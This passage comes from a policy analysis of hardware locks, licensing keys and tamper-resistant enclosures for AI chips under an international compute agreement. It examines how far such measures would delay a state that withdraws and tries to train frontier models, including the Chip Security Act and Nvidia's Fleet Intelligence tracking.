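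Baker's team suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation, and making the refusal a violation in its own right. But equipment also breaks down, so the other parties would probably want to rule out a fault before responding. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents stops reporting, and the other parties notice after a day and investigate for a week. If the state began a run of 10^26 FLOP when the reports stopped, they would have about 15 days left before it finished. A run of 10^24 FLOP would probably have finished before anyone noticed.

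The warning is useful only if the other parties can respond in the time it gives them. They might restart their own programmes or impose sanctions, but few governments could agree on either in 15 days unless they had settled the response in advance.

Some sources of information would remain after the state left. Intelligence agencies do not need the state's permission, and Baker's team includes human sources and intercepted communications among their methods. A whistleblower could still come forward, at greater personal risk. The other states could learn from these sources how far the departing state had got, but this would not slow it down.

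### Equipment that the data centre cannot run without

Monitoring equipment delays a state only if the chips cannot do useful work without it, or if removing it damages something the state needs. The table compares the main types on that basis. The delays are inferences from how the equipment works, because nobody has tested them in a real data centre.

| Equipment | What the state loses by removing it | Delay before training |
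| --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation and location checks | Signed reports | None |
| Power meters, cameras and seals | Readings, pictures and proof that racks stayed closed | None |
| Passive network tap | A copy of the traffic | At most the time to reconnect cables |
| Mutually verified data centre | Reruns of declared work | None, unless the state needs the chips there |
| Limit on network speed | Nothing it wants to keep | Time to install a faster network |
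| Interlock in a replaceable part | Traffic between chips, until it fits a substitute | Time to fit substitutes |
| Interlock bound to the chip | Traffic between chips | Time to defeat the device |

Of the measures here that impose any real delay, a limit on network speed is the simplest to build. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection can carry the text that a finished model produces but not the updates that chips exchange in training, at least not fast enough. One group of 128 H100s, running at half its peak rate, would need six months to reach 10^24 FLOP. To train faster, a departing state would have to connect the groups with faster cables and switches, and the delay would depend largely on whether it already had them. The limit would also slow training less if developers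 found ways to train with very little communication, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

An interlock is a device that all traffic must pass through and that can block it, such as the FlexHEG's guarantee processor. For checking compliance, it provides much the same evidence as a passive tap, and Baker's team places the FlexHEG in the same layer as network taps. When a state leaves the agreement, its engineers can remove a passive tap without interrupting the exchange of data between chips, but if they remove an interlock, the chips can't work together until the engineers provide another route for the data.

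Providing that route may not take long. Suppose the interlock sits in the network card of each of 100,000 chips, and the state has bought ordinary cards in advance. If 100 technicians are at work around the clock and each card takes 15 minutes to replace, they would finish in a little over ten days. The first 10,000 chips would be ready after about 25 hours and could reach 10^24 FLOP just over two days later, so the whole breakout would take about three and a half days.

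A longer delay requires a chip that will not work with a substitute interlock. The designer could make the chip accept only data signed by the interlock, or put both inside an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, an option Scher and Thiergart mention for the FlexHEG. The state would then have to defeat the device, so its breakout time would depend on how well the device resisted attack.

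Attestation can similarly become a lock if a chip must pass it before receiving something it needs. For example, a cloud company can withhold the key to an encrypted model until the chip passes. This would do little to constrain a state that had trained the model itself and kept a copy. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on a chip that would run only code approved by both sides, though they doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

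Baker's team advises caution with monitoring equipment that doubles as enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Passive equipment could still be used to verify compliance during the agreement, but it would hardly delay a party that decided to leave.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Companies have begun to deploy attestation and location checks, though to enforce export controls rather than an AI agreement. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. By early November, Nvidia had made it a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia could withhold from companies that refused.

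On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the service, so that they could show American auditors which chips they had and where. The service covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News (*Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). That is about as many as the single large data centre in the examples above has. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery.

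Nvidia's announcement gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how the company would verify locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid noted in *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia also had not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply.

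Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip. The customer installs and manages the program, which reads data from the server but does not change any settings. When the service first appeared, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to join. The new requirement partly addresses that criticism for the cloud companies it covers. But an operator in a state that was leaving an agreement could delete the program and its chips would run as before. The operator would lose only the monitoring service and, perhaps, its good standing with Nvidia.

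### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. Eastland reported that congressional leaders cleared it for the defence bill after only minimal changes, but as of 4 December Congress had not yet released or passed the final package. Under the usual procedure, described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, both chambers still had to approve the package before it could go to the president.

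*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Besides hardware, the term includes audits at the customer's site, regular confirmation from an American company that it still controls the chips, and location checks based on response times. Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different countries and customers.

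The text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct Commerce to demand physical changes to hardware for location checks. If a state expelled the auditors and blocked the location checks, neither the law nor Fleet Intelligence would stop its chips from running.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia requires some customers to use tracking software. It may still hold for owners who try to cheat because, as TecnoAndroid points out, the number of processors covered does not measure how well the system prevents diversion. Huizenga's text would have Commerce study how well the mechanisms prevent diversion within two years and estimate the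 cost of defeating them on a large scale. Designers of locks for an AI agreement would need the same information.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" audits, because owners who know the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the bill allows but does not require Commerce to keep a register of exported chips and their users, though such a register could help verify a later treaty.

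Huizenga's text, however, does not apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. In an agreement between the United States and China, the register could therefore help Washington locate many exported American chips, but it would give Beijing no information about American data centres.

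## Who holds the keys and whether the remaining parties could revoke

Requiring an operating licence discourages a state from leaving only if that state cannot sign its own. Before anyone builds the chips, the parties have to decide whose signatures the chips will accept. This decision determines whether the remaining parties can stop a departing state's chips from running, and whether that state can stop theirs.

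No multi-government lock of this kind exists yet. Ansari rates multiparty cryptographic control of training as speculative, one grade below licensing, and reports that nobody has built a prototype. Open practical questions include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not answer, who chooses the signatories, and how much the approvals would delay a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, covers only their technical feasibility, not the institutions that would use them, but a signing rule involves both because it builds an institution's voting rule into a chip.

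Some proposals would have governments approve each large training run separately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes multisignature protocols that divide the power to start a frontier run among several parties. A state that left the agreement would have no unused approvals for new runs, though it could presumably finish a run that the others had already approved. The rest of this section covers licences and rules that need regular renewal, because researchers have worked those out in more detail.

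### The manufacturer, or each state for itself

The simplest arrangement leaves the key with the manufacturer or its government. That government could then lock out any other state, but it could leave the agreement without being locked out itself. For most of today's AI chips, that would be the U.S. government.

The United States might keep this advantage even if several governments shared the licensing keys. If engineers add licensing through a firmware update, the licence check is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware that Nvidia has signed. The United States could leave the agreement and order Nvidia to sign a version without the check. To prevent this, the other parties would also need some control over the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware.

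At the other extreme, each state signs for the chips on its own territory, so a departing state would go on signing. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a binding commitment, in which the owner sets a chip to follow certain rules for a fixed time and cannot cancel them early. Suppose every state commits its chips for 12 months and renews the commitment every six. A state that decides to leave is still bound for at least six months, and its missed renewal warns the others. No foreign government holds a key to its chips, and the state can still do any computing the rules permit, so a binding commitment lengthens breakout time without adding much exit cost.

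### Three approvers, one of whom leaves

The remaining options share the power to sign among several approvers. Suppose A, B and C each hold one key, every chip needs its own licence, and A leaves. The table compares the possible rules. For the manufacturer's rule, suppose also that the chips come from B.

| Who must sign | A's chips after A leaves | B's and C's chips | Danger while A is a member |
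| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer's government (B) | Stop if B refuses | C's stop if B refuses | B can cut off A or C |
| Each state, for its own chips | Keep running | Keep running | None |
| Any one of the three | Keep running | Keep running | None |
| Any two of the three | Stop if B and C refuse | Keep running | B and C can cut off A |
| All three | Stop if B or C refuses | Stop if A refuses | Any one can stop everyone |

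Under one possible rule, any one approver's signature is enough to renew chips. Aarne and Petrie mention this rule as a protection against abuse, since chips would stop only if every approver refused. But it would also let an approver that left the agreement renew its own chips, so the locks would not penalize it for leaving.

If all three must sign, B and C can freeze A's chips, but A can also freeze theirs. The threat of a freeze might deter A from leaving, or A might use it to extract concessions. If the agreement is meant to stop frontier development, a general freeze would at least prevent everyone from training a forbidden model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some people might welcome such a veto for this reason, particularly if it applied only to chips for AI research and not to those serving customers.

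Of the three rules that share the power to sign, only two-of-three lets B and C stop A's chips and keep their own running without A's consent. But A still has a valid key and needs only one more signature, which either B or C could supply in return for money or an alliance. The rule also counts signatures from members and former members equally. If A and B left together, they could renew their own chips and lock out C, the only state still in the agreement.

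More generally, suppose there are *n* keys, a chip needs *k* signatures, and the departing states hold *v* of the keys. The remaining parties can lock the departing states out and keep their own chips running only if

*v* < *k* ≤ *n* − *v*.

The first half means that the departing states cannot renew alone, and the second means that the others can renew without them. With five approvers and one departure, *k* could be 2, 3 or 4. Setting *k* at 4 is hardest on the departing state, which would need three allies to renew, but it would also let any two approvers stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

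With two approvers, no value of *k* works. If *k* is 1, each can renew its own chips without the other's approval, and if *k* is 2, each can freeze the other's chips. MIRI's draft has this problem because it begins with a council of two, the United States and China. Adding a third approver and requiring two approvals would fix it, but the third approver would then decide which of the two rivals kept its chips. If one rival left the agreement, the third approver could help the other lock it out, or side with it and lock out the rival that stayed. It is hard to think of a government that both Washington and Beijing would trust with that choice.

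Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, because otherwise the rest could collude against them. A state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a decision. (They give *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) But if a state can also block renewals, the others cannot renew without it after it leaves, so they cannot impose a one-sided lockout. An agreement could give major states a veto over new rules and still allow a one-sided lockout, provided that renewals needed fewer signatures than new rules.

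### A state without a key

Most countries would not be approvers. Suppose a fourth state, D, has imported its chips and now wants to leave the agreement. Under the two-of-three rule, D must persuade two approvers to keep signing for it so that its chips keep running. If one signature were enough, a single friendly approver could keep them running even if the other two refused to sign. If all three had to sign, any one of them could shut down D's chips by refusing.

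D cannot retaliate under any of these rules, because nobody needs its signature. Under licensing, D would therefore lose more by leaving than A would, although A is more likely to be able to train a dangerous model. If all three signatures were necessary and A left and refused to sign, D's chips would stop along with B's and C's, even though D had kept to the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a key and act together as one approver. This would give D some influence as a member, but the shared key would help D leave only if the rest of its bloc supported its exit. When all approvers must agree, each extra one also makes new rules harder to adopt, because the approver least worried about a risk can block a rule against it.

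### Verification-based and ruleset-based agreements

In the designs described so far, the approvers decide only whether chips may run. In a ruleset-based agreement, they also decide what the chips may do. For example, the rules might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passed safety checks. In a verification-based agreement, the hardware only proves compliance. Nobody abroad holds a key that a state's chips need, so the remaining parties have nothing to revoke.

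Aarne and Petrie claim that a ruleset stops a state from suddenly abandoning the agreement, because the state cannot rewrite the rules alone. Under a verification-based agreement, every state still has large amounts of unrestricted computing power that it could immediately switch to forbidden training. They fear this could set off a very rapid race. Their claim seems right for chips that carry a working FlexHEG, but it depends on the device withstanding attack and on the state having few chips without one.

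A ruleset alone does not let the remaining parties switch off one state's chips, because it applies equally to everyone. Aarne and Petrie class the power to restrict particular users as a separate "discretionary" mechanism. If a state left the agreement under a ruleset, its chips would still block forbidden training but could do everything else. The ruleset would therefore lengthen breakout time, but the state would lose little by leaving. Revocation would also take away the permitted computing.

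### Updates, extensions and the baseline

A ruleset needs updates as AI changes and as engineers find flaws in the device. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed that a quorum of authorised parties sign each update. Aarne and Petrie's version requires more signatures to change the rules than to prolong them.

1. All the approvers sign an update, which contains the new firmware and rules. The FlexHEG checks the signatures against public keys that the manufacturer stored in it during assembly.
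2. The update has a limited lifetime, three months in the authors' example, which the device measures with its own clock. Owners are expected to install the next update before the time runs out.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current one.
4. If the chip receives neither an update nor an extension, it locks down or reverts to a restrictive baseline.

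Petrie and Aarne give sample code for the checking procedure. The procedure ignores signatures from unknown parties and counts each approver only once, so A cannot reach the threshold by signing twice.

Extensions prevent a disagreement from shutting down every data centre. Without them, any approver could demand concessions as the deadline approached. But an extension needs a majority, so with three approvers, any two could still refuse one and make demands of the third. Letting a single approver sign an extension would prevent this, but if all three later agreed on stricter rules, one approver could secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

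Suppose A leaves the day after everyone has installed a three-month update. B and C can extend the current rules without A, so their chips keep running. But they cannot change the rules, because a new update needs A's signature. This means they cannot patch a security flaw, or relax their own limits to keep up if A defeats its locks and starts training. They also cannot remove A's key from the list of approvers, because that requires an update signed by A.

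The parties could write an exit clause into the original ruleset that lets B and C act alone once A has withdrawn, but the withdrawal would be hard for a chip to verify. If the chip requires a notice signed by A, A can leave in bad faith and refuse to sign one. If a notice from B and C is enough, they can declare at any time that A has left, even if it has not.

The baseline limits what anyone loses when the signatures stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the baseline might always allow two kinds of work: any computing on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and particular tasks that authorities have approved as safe, such as running a specified model with its safeguards in place. If the baseline permitted isolated clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, each would need four years at half its peak rate to reach the MIRI agreement's ceiling of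 10^24 FLOP. A departing state could keep running many of its ordinary AI services but could no longer train large models quickly.

That might make revocation more acceptable to states, and less harmful if used unfairly. It would also reduce the exit cost, perhaps to very little for a government that mainly wanted to run existing models. But nobody could reliably force owners to correct a mistake in the baseline later, because a chip could always fall back to the original version. A departing state could therefore exploit any loophole in the baseline for as long as its chips lasted.

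### Licences for particular chips

An extension is a file, and in the scheme above the same file works on every chip. If B and C sign one for their own data centres, many operators will receive it, and A needs only one copy. A's chips would accept the two valid signatures and keep running. B and C would have to choose between letting A's chips run and letting their own stop.

The copied extension only prolongs the existing rules, so A's chips would still block forbidden training. A would keep all its permitted computing and lose almost nothing by leaving, but its breakout time would be no shorter. Copying would be more dangerous if B and C relaxed the rules for themselves, because the same update would free A's chips too. Copying would also defeat a scheme that used licences that work on any chip, which is why the designs described earlier tie each licence to one chip.

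The other parties can revoke A's access only if each licence or extension is limited to particular chips or places. Scher and Thiergart describe a firmware licence that contains the chip's identity and an expiry date and is signed by a regulator or "counterparty". B and C would then renew the licences for chips in their own countries and in D, but not in A.

The remaining parties would need an accurate register of which state holds each chip. Even then, A might obtain licences through a company in C that claimed to have the chips in its own building. The remaining parties could require a location check before each licence renewal, but this would work only if nobody could extract the chip's identity key.

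They could also revoke by region. In this design, a chip runs only if it gets a quick reply from an approved "landmark" server nearby. B and C would withdraw approval from the landmarks in A without having to list any chips. But A could seize the servers on its territory and keep them running, so each landmark's approval would have to expire unless the other parties renewed it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips might accept replies from landmarks from several states, so that no single state could disable the chips. If A's own landmarks were included, the region lock would not work against A.

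A region lock would also stop chips in A that belonged to foreign companies. Locking only the chips on a list could spare the foreign-owned ones, but A could then seize them and use them until their licences ran out.

### A state that has already freed its chips

Aarne and Petrie warn that a ruleset could leave the remaining parties worse off than the state that broke the agreement. Suppose state A secretly discovers a flaw that lets it free a very large number of its FlexHEGs. It stays in the agreement while it prepares, then withholds its signature from the other states. Without a provision for extensions, their chips lock down when the current update expires, while A's keep running.

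Majority extensions would keep B's and C's chips working, but still under the old rules, so A would be the only state able to train without limits. To do the same, B and C would have to get past their own locks, and A would have had a long head start. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this disadvantage could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many key states.

If two of the three approvers could also change the rules, B and C could free their own chips without A. They would need to know what had happened and sign the change quickly. But this protection against a cheat would require each approver to give up its veto, so B and C could also impose new rules on A while it was a loyal member.

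### Lost, stolen and secretly used keys

An approver that leaves the agreement keeps its own key. If renewing its chips requires two of three keys, it needs to steal only one more to renew them indefinitely. If renewal requires four of five, it needs to steal three.

The usual response to a stolen key is to replace it. B and C could issue an update with a new list of keys, but A would not install it, so its chips would keep accepting the old ones. Replacement is impossible on any chip with Petrie's security blocks, because the public key is part of the wiring. If the design allows new keys, the parties could change them routinely while A was still a member and had to install updates. That would make keys stolen years earlier useless, but a key stolen after the last change would still work.

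The damage other thieves could do depends on what the keys control. A key that only renews licences cannot stop anyone's chips, but thieves with enough keys to change the ruleset could sign an update that disabled the chips of anyone who installed it. Petrie and Aarne also recommend signatures that would resist attack by a quantum computer, since an attacker who could forge signatures would not need to steal keys.

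If all three approvers must sign every renewal and one loses its key, every chip eventually stops working. Requiring only two of the three signatures would allow renewals to continue after the loss, but both remaining key holders would have to agree to each one.

B might also worry that C was secretly signing for A. A signature proves that C signed, but B could not conclude that C had not signed just because no signature was published. Petrie and Aarne say an approver could probably show that it had not signed something only with hardware-backed evidence from every device holding its private key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each key inside a guarantee processor that gives every signature a serial number or time stamp and prevents conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to future research. In the meantime, B could look for signs that A's data centres were still running, such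 as heat or power use, but these would not show who had signed.

### Pressure on states that stay

The power to revoke a departing state's licences can also be used against a current member. Under the two-of-three rule, B and C could threaten A's data centres during a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie give other examples: a controlling majority might slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state used, or try to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. The agreement could forbid such uses, but the chips would not enforce that ban because they would check only the signatures.

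Requiring fewer signatures for renewal would protect members from unfair demands. If only two of five approvers had to sign, A could provide one signature itself, and its chips would stop only if the other four all refused. But a state that had left to train a forbidden model would also need only one other approver to keep its chips running.

Longer licences give a member more time to contest a revocation, but they also give a departing state more time to use its chips. A state that leaves with 90 days left on its licences can keep using its chips for those 90 days, though only for permitted work if a ruleset is in force.

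Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet", in which the rules can only become more permissive. The chips start with strict limits that never expire, and owners install an update only if they want the extra freedom it gives. Nobody can revoke permissions already granted, so B and C cannot coerce A by threatening to do so. If A leaves, it keeps the computing it was permitted but remains bound by the limits. A ratchet may be better than revocation if the agreement is meant more to lengthen breakout time than to raise the exit cost.

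The ratchet works well if the rules start strict and are loosened as the parties learn which kinds of work are safe. It is poorly suited to new dangers, because the approvers cannot tighten a limit after better algorithms have made smaller training runs risky. They also cannot force owners to install security patches, and a state planning to leave would have good reason to keep a flawed version.

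## How well the locks hold once the state stops cooperating

Keeping the keys abroad delays a departing state only until its engineers get the chips running without them. While the state is still a member, the engineers have to work in secret, because inspectors check the seals for signs of tampering. After an open withdrawal, the inspections stop and the engineers can work around the clock in their own data centre.

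Tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has interfered with a chip, can be enough inside an agreement, because evidence of tampering has consequences there. Once the state has left, the only obstacle to its using chips whose keys are held abroad is tamper resistance, which makes interference slow and expensive.

### What a broken seal is worth

Ansari argues that chips under an agreement do not have to be tamper-proof. For companies and well-funded private groups, bypassing the lock only has to cost more than complying. For states, Ansari proposes a standard modelled on International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. If a government attacks its own chips, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

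This standard suits a state that wants to remain a member. If such a state tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one damaged chip, provided the seals work. The other parties could then refuse to renew the state's licences while most of its chips were still locked.

Tamper evidence does not make it harder for a state to leave an agreement. A state that has announced its withdrawal has already accepted the consequences of being seen to leave, so broken seals add no further penalty. The seals are still useful during a notice period, when they show whether the state has started tampering before its withdrawal takes effect. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, but say that a guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before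 an attacker can get past the lock.

Ansari also argues that altering thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, even for a very capable state. This argument could still hold after a state withdraws, because it depends on the cost of the work and not on anyone watching.

### Enclosures that disable the chip

A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors in its walls, such as a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation. A battery keeps them running when the power is off. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways the enclosure could respond to an intrusion.

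The simplest lock erases the chip's secret keys. The chip can then no longer sign attestation reports, which matters little to a state that has already stopped sending them. Erasure delays a departing state only if the chip cannot run without the keys, for example because its firmware is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could use one working copy of the firmware on every chip. A single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

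The alternative is to damage the chip. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses across it. An antifuse is a tiny connection that a high voltage closes permanently, and an intrusion would trigger enough of them to make the chip unusable for good. Antifuses have to be part of the original chip design, but capacitors that release a destructive voltage are easier to add to existing boards. A more experimental option is a thin layer of reactive material that burns out the circuits.

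*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends linking these protections so that each can trigger the others, which prevents an attacker from studying them one by one. It also warns that the connections between a chip, its memory and the rest of the system may be weaker than the chip itself.

A recent AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Parts in a data centre also fail often. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run by Meta on 16,000 H100s that suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, with confirmed hardware faults behind 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If technicians cannot open an enclosure to replace a failed part, they have to discard it or install spare chips inside from the start. A false alarm would destroy a working chip worth about $30,000.

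Small devices with strong enclosures already exist. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products held the highest rating under the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

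### Freeing one chip and freeing a fleet

A state gains little from unlocking a single chip. What matters is how many it can free each day once its engineers have a method that works. If they free *r* chips a day, and each chip joins the training run immediately at half its peak rate, the time to complete a run of *F* FLOP is

*t* = √(2*F* ÷ (*r* × 4.3 × 10^19)) days,

where 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP is one H100's daily output. The table applies this to a fleet of 100,000 H100s. It flatters the state slightly, since real training runs do not absorb new chips so smoothly.

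| Chips freed per day | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 months | 5.9 years |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| All at once | 5.6 hours | 3 weeks |

Ansari's argument about cost is much stronger for a run of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI agreement. To keep the state from reaching 10^26 FLOP for a year, the locks would have to limit it to unlocking about 35 chips a day. For 10^24 FLOP, the limit would be one chip every three days. A few hundred chips are enough to reach that ceiling if the state can wait several months.

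Petrie and Aarne point out that a large enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is quicker to design than one around each chip, but an attacker who opens it reaches every chip inside. With 72 chips to a rack, a state could reach 1,000 chips by opening only 14 enclosures.

Petrie's security blocks would instead make each chip harder to unlock. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and an attacker must defeat most of them, freeing 200 chips takes more than a million alterations. The common tools for editing circuits are also too coarse for the smallest features of advanced chips. But the design's stated aim is only to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Since 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in two to three days, the design could meet its aim and still leave the state enough chips to break a low compute ceiling.

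Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one block once designers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuit. An H100 seems to have room for larger blocks, since even if each one grew fivefold, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5 per cent of its transistors. Designing the protection may be harder, because smartcard makers have found it expensive to get right.

The cost per chip stops mattering if the engineers find a flaw they can exploit through software. Every chip of the same type runs the same code, so a method that works on one works on all of them, and Petrie and Aarne expect that the state could apply it across its entire fleet. The last row of the table then applies. The other parties could not repair the flaw, because the state would no longer install their updates.

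Designers can reduce this risk but probably not remove it. Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none, so that one mistake does not unlock everything. According to Aarne and Petrie, engineers can also formally verify firmware and circuit logic to a degree not possible for physical defences such as enclosures. An enclosure is therefore more likely to have an undiscovered weakness, but an attacker usually has to work on each enclosure separately to exploit it.

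### What a state has that a smuggler lacks

Most lock designs are meant to stop a smuggler or a secret private project. Petrie's main adversary is a clandestine group with about $1 billion, and he treats a state that openly unlocks its own chips only as a more ambitious case. At around $31,000 a chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s holds about $3 billion of hardware, so a government could spend more than $1 billion on unlocking the chips and still spend less than they are worth.

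A smuggler also has to move the chips, hide them and find power for them, whereas a departing state already has them cooled and connected in a working data centre. Petrie and Aarne suppose that a covert state operation might involve hundreds of specialists, while an open one could use thousands. An open operation could also run many workstations in parallel, so that more chips are unlocked per day. Some states also have laboratories for examining faulty chips, which contain much of the equipment an attack would need.

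The state can research how to defeat the locks before it leaves. If its engineers have a method ready when it withdraws, the locks add only the time needed to apply it. An agreement could make this preparation harder by limiting access to spare devices. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and having each device log when it is switched off so that inspectors can ask why. But they also want security researchers to receive sample devices to look for flaws, and a government planning to leave could learn from the same samples.

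The hardest case is a state whose own companies designed or made the chip. Its engineers may have the full plans, and they could have hidden a weakness in the chip years earlier. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change at the factory affects an entire production run.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and build the enclosures for its rival's chips. Each bloc would then want to make the enclosures as strong as possible, and a state leaving the agreement would not have the plans for the ones around its own chips. Aarne and Petrie advise against having rivals design each other's guarantee processors, because a bloc could plant a flaw that disabled the other's chips.

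They also propose testing one finished device in every thousand, including detailed imaging. If a state slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample contained at least one. The sample would almost certainly contain one if there were 10,000, but the chance would be under 10 per cent if there were only 100, and 100 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months. The state would have to get those devices into its own data centres, which Aarne and Petrie would prevent by assigning devices to customers at random. Even if the sample contained an altered device, the testers would have to recognise the alteration. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed the available countermeasures from design to fabrication and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

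### The record of trusted hardware

Many processors already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. The record of these environments is the closest available evidence of how well locks on existing chips would hold.

The security record of trusted execution environments is not encouraging. In a review published in April 2026, Ansari calls the history of Intel's version, SGX, "cautionary". Researchers repeatedly found ways to defeat its protections, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Ansari also cites recent tests that still found design flaws and crashes in systems built on TrustZone, a similar technology for Arm processors. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that serious flaws in trusted execution environments are still discovered from time to time, including some that an attacker can exploit without opening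 the machine.

Most of these products do not promise to resist physical attacks. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that current versions are not secure against someone with access to the hardware and depend on an honest manufacturer. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says the same of the H100's protections for confidential data. Petrie and Aarne found in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its system could withstand sophisticated tampering.

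Manufacturers built these products to protect cloud customers from each other and from remote intruders, and had to keep the processors fast and cheap. A device designed for a treaty, with a simple processor and a strong enclosure, could resist tampering much better. But a licence added to today's chips by a firmware update would rely on their existing protections, and there is little reason to expect those to hold for long against a government.

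### Chips built without locks

When an agreement begins, most chips in use will have no lock designed into them. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census, based on manufacturers' sales records and government registers, and then recall some of the chips to fit them with FlexHEGs.

CNAS (2024) recommended trying early firmware licences on exported chips, with tamper-evident hardware as the next step. But it distinguished between mostly cooperative, secretly hostile and openly hostile owners, and a state leaving the agreement is in the last group. Petrie and Aarne say signed firmware is harder to get around than ordinary software but does not fully resist physical attack.

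Equipment outside the chip could add some protection, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research. An enclosure fitted after the chip is made could destroy the chip with capacitors but not with antifuses, which have to be built into the chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres with two to ten person-years of work, and have something usable within one to three years. That would be soon enough to cover many existing chips. But this equipment is tamper-evident and stops being useful once the state leaves the agreement. They treat an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state as a possible separate project, if promising designs emerge.

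Retrofitting would also have to reach nearly every chip, because 64 unlocked H100s running at half their peak rate would pass 10^24 FLOP in a year. Passing 10^26 FLOP in a year would take about 6,400, so a limit at that level would leave much more room for chips that the parties miss or cannot modify. Baker's team says that insecure chips may need to be replaced where retrofitting fails, at a cost of about $3 billion for 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

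Waiting for old chips to become obsolete is cheaper, but they become obsolete within three to four years only for frontier work. Under a fixed ceiling, an unlocked chip stays useful to a departing state until it breaks, and better training methods can make it more useful over time.

### How long a lock would last

Petrie gives one figure that looks like an estimate of resistance, but it covers only guessing attacks on one type of security block, which uses no cryptography and relies on a long secret shared with the licensor. After five years of monthly licences, half of that secret would have been exposed, and an attacker would need about 34 million guesses to forge a licence, or about a year at one guess a second. A state would presumably look for a faster method.

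*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that the longer chips are in service, the more time adversaries have to find a way past their protections. A lock that takes three years to defeat might therefore give a state's neighbours no protection if the state leaves the agreement in the chips' fourth year of service. The first locks may also be the weakest, since early versions may have to compromise on security, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

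There appears to be no published estimate of how many months or years any of these locks would hold against a state that had the chips and no longer admitted inspectors. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether an enclosure could withstand such a state at all.

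## Chips made at home and chips kept out of sight

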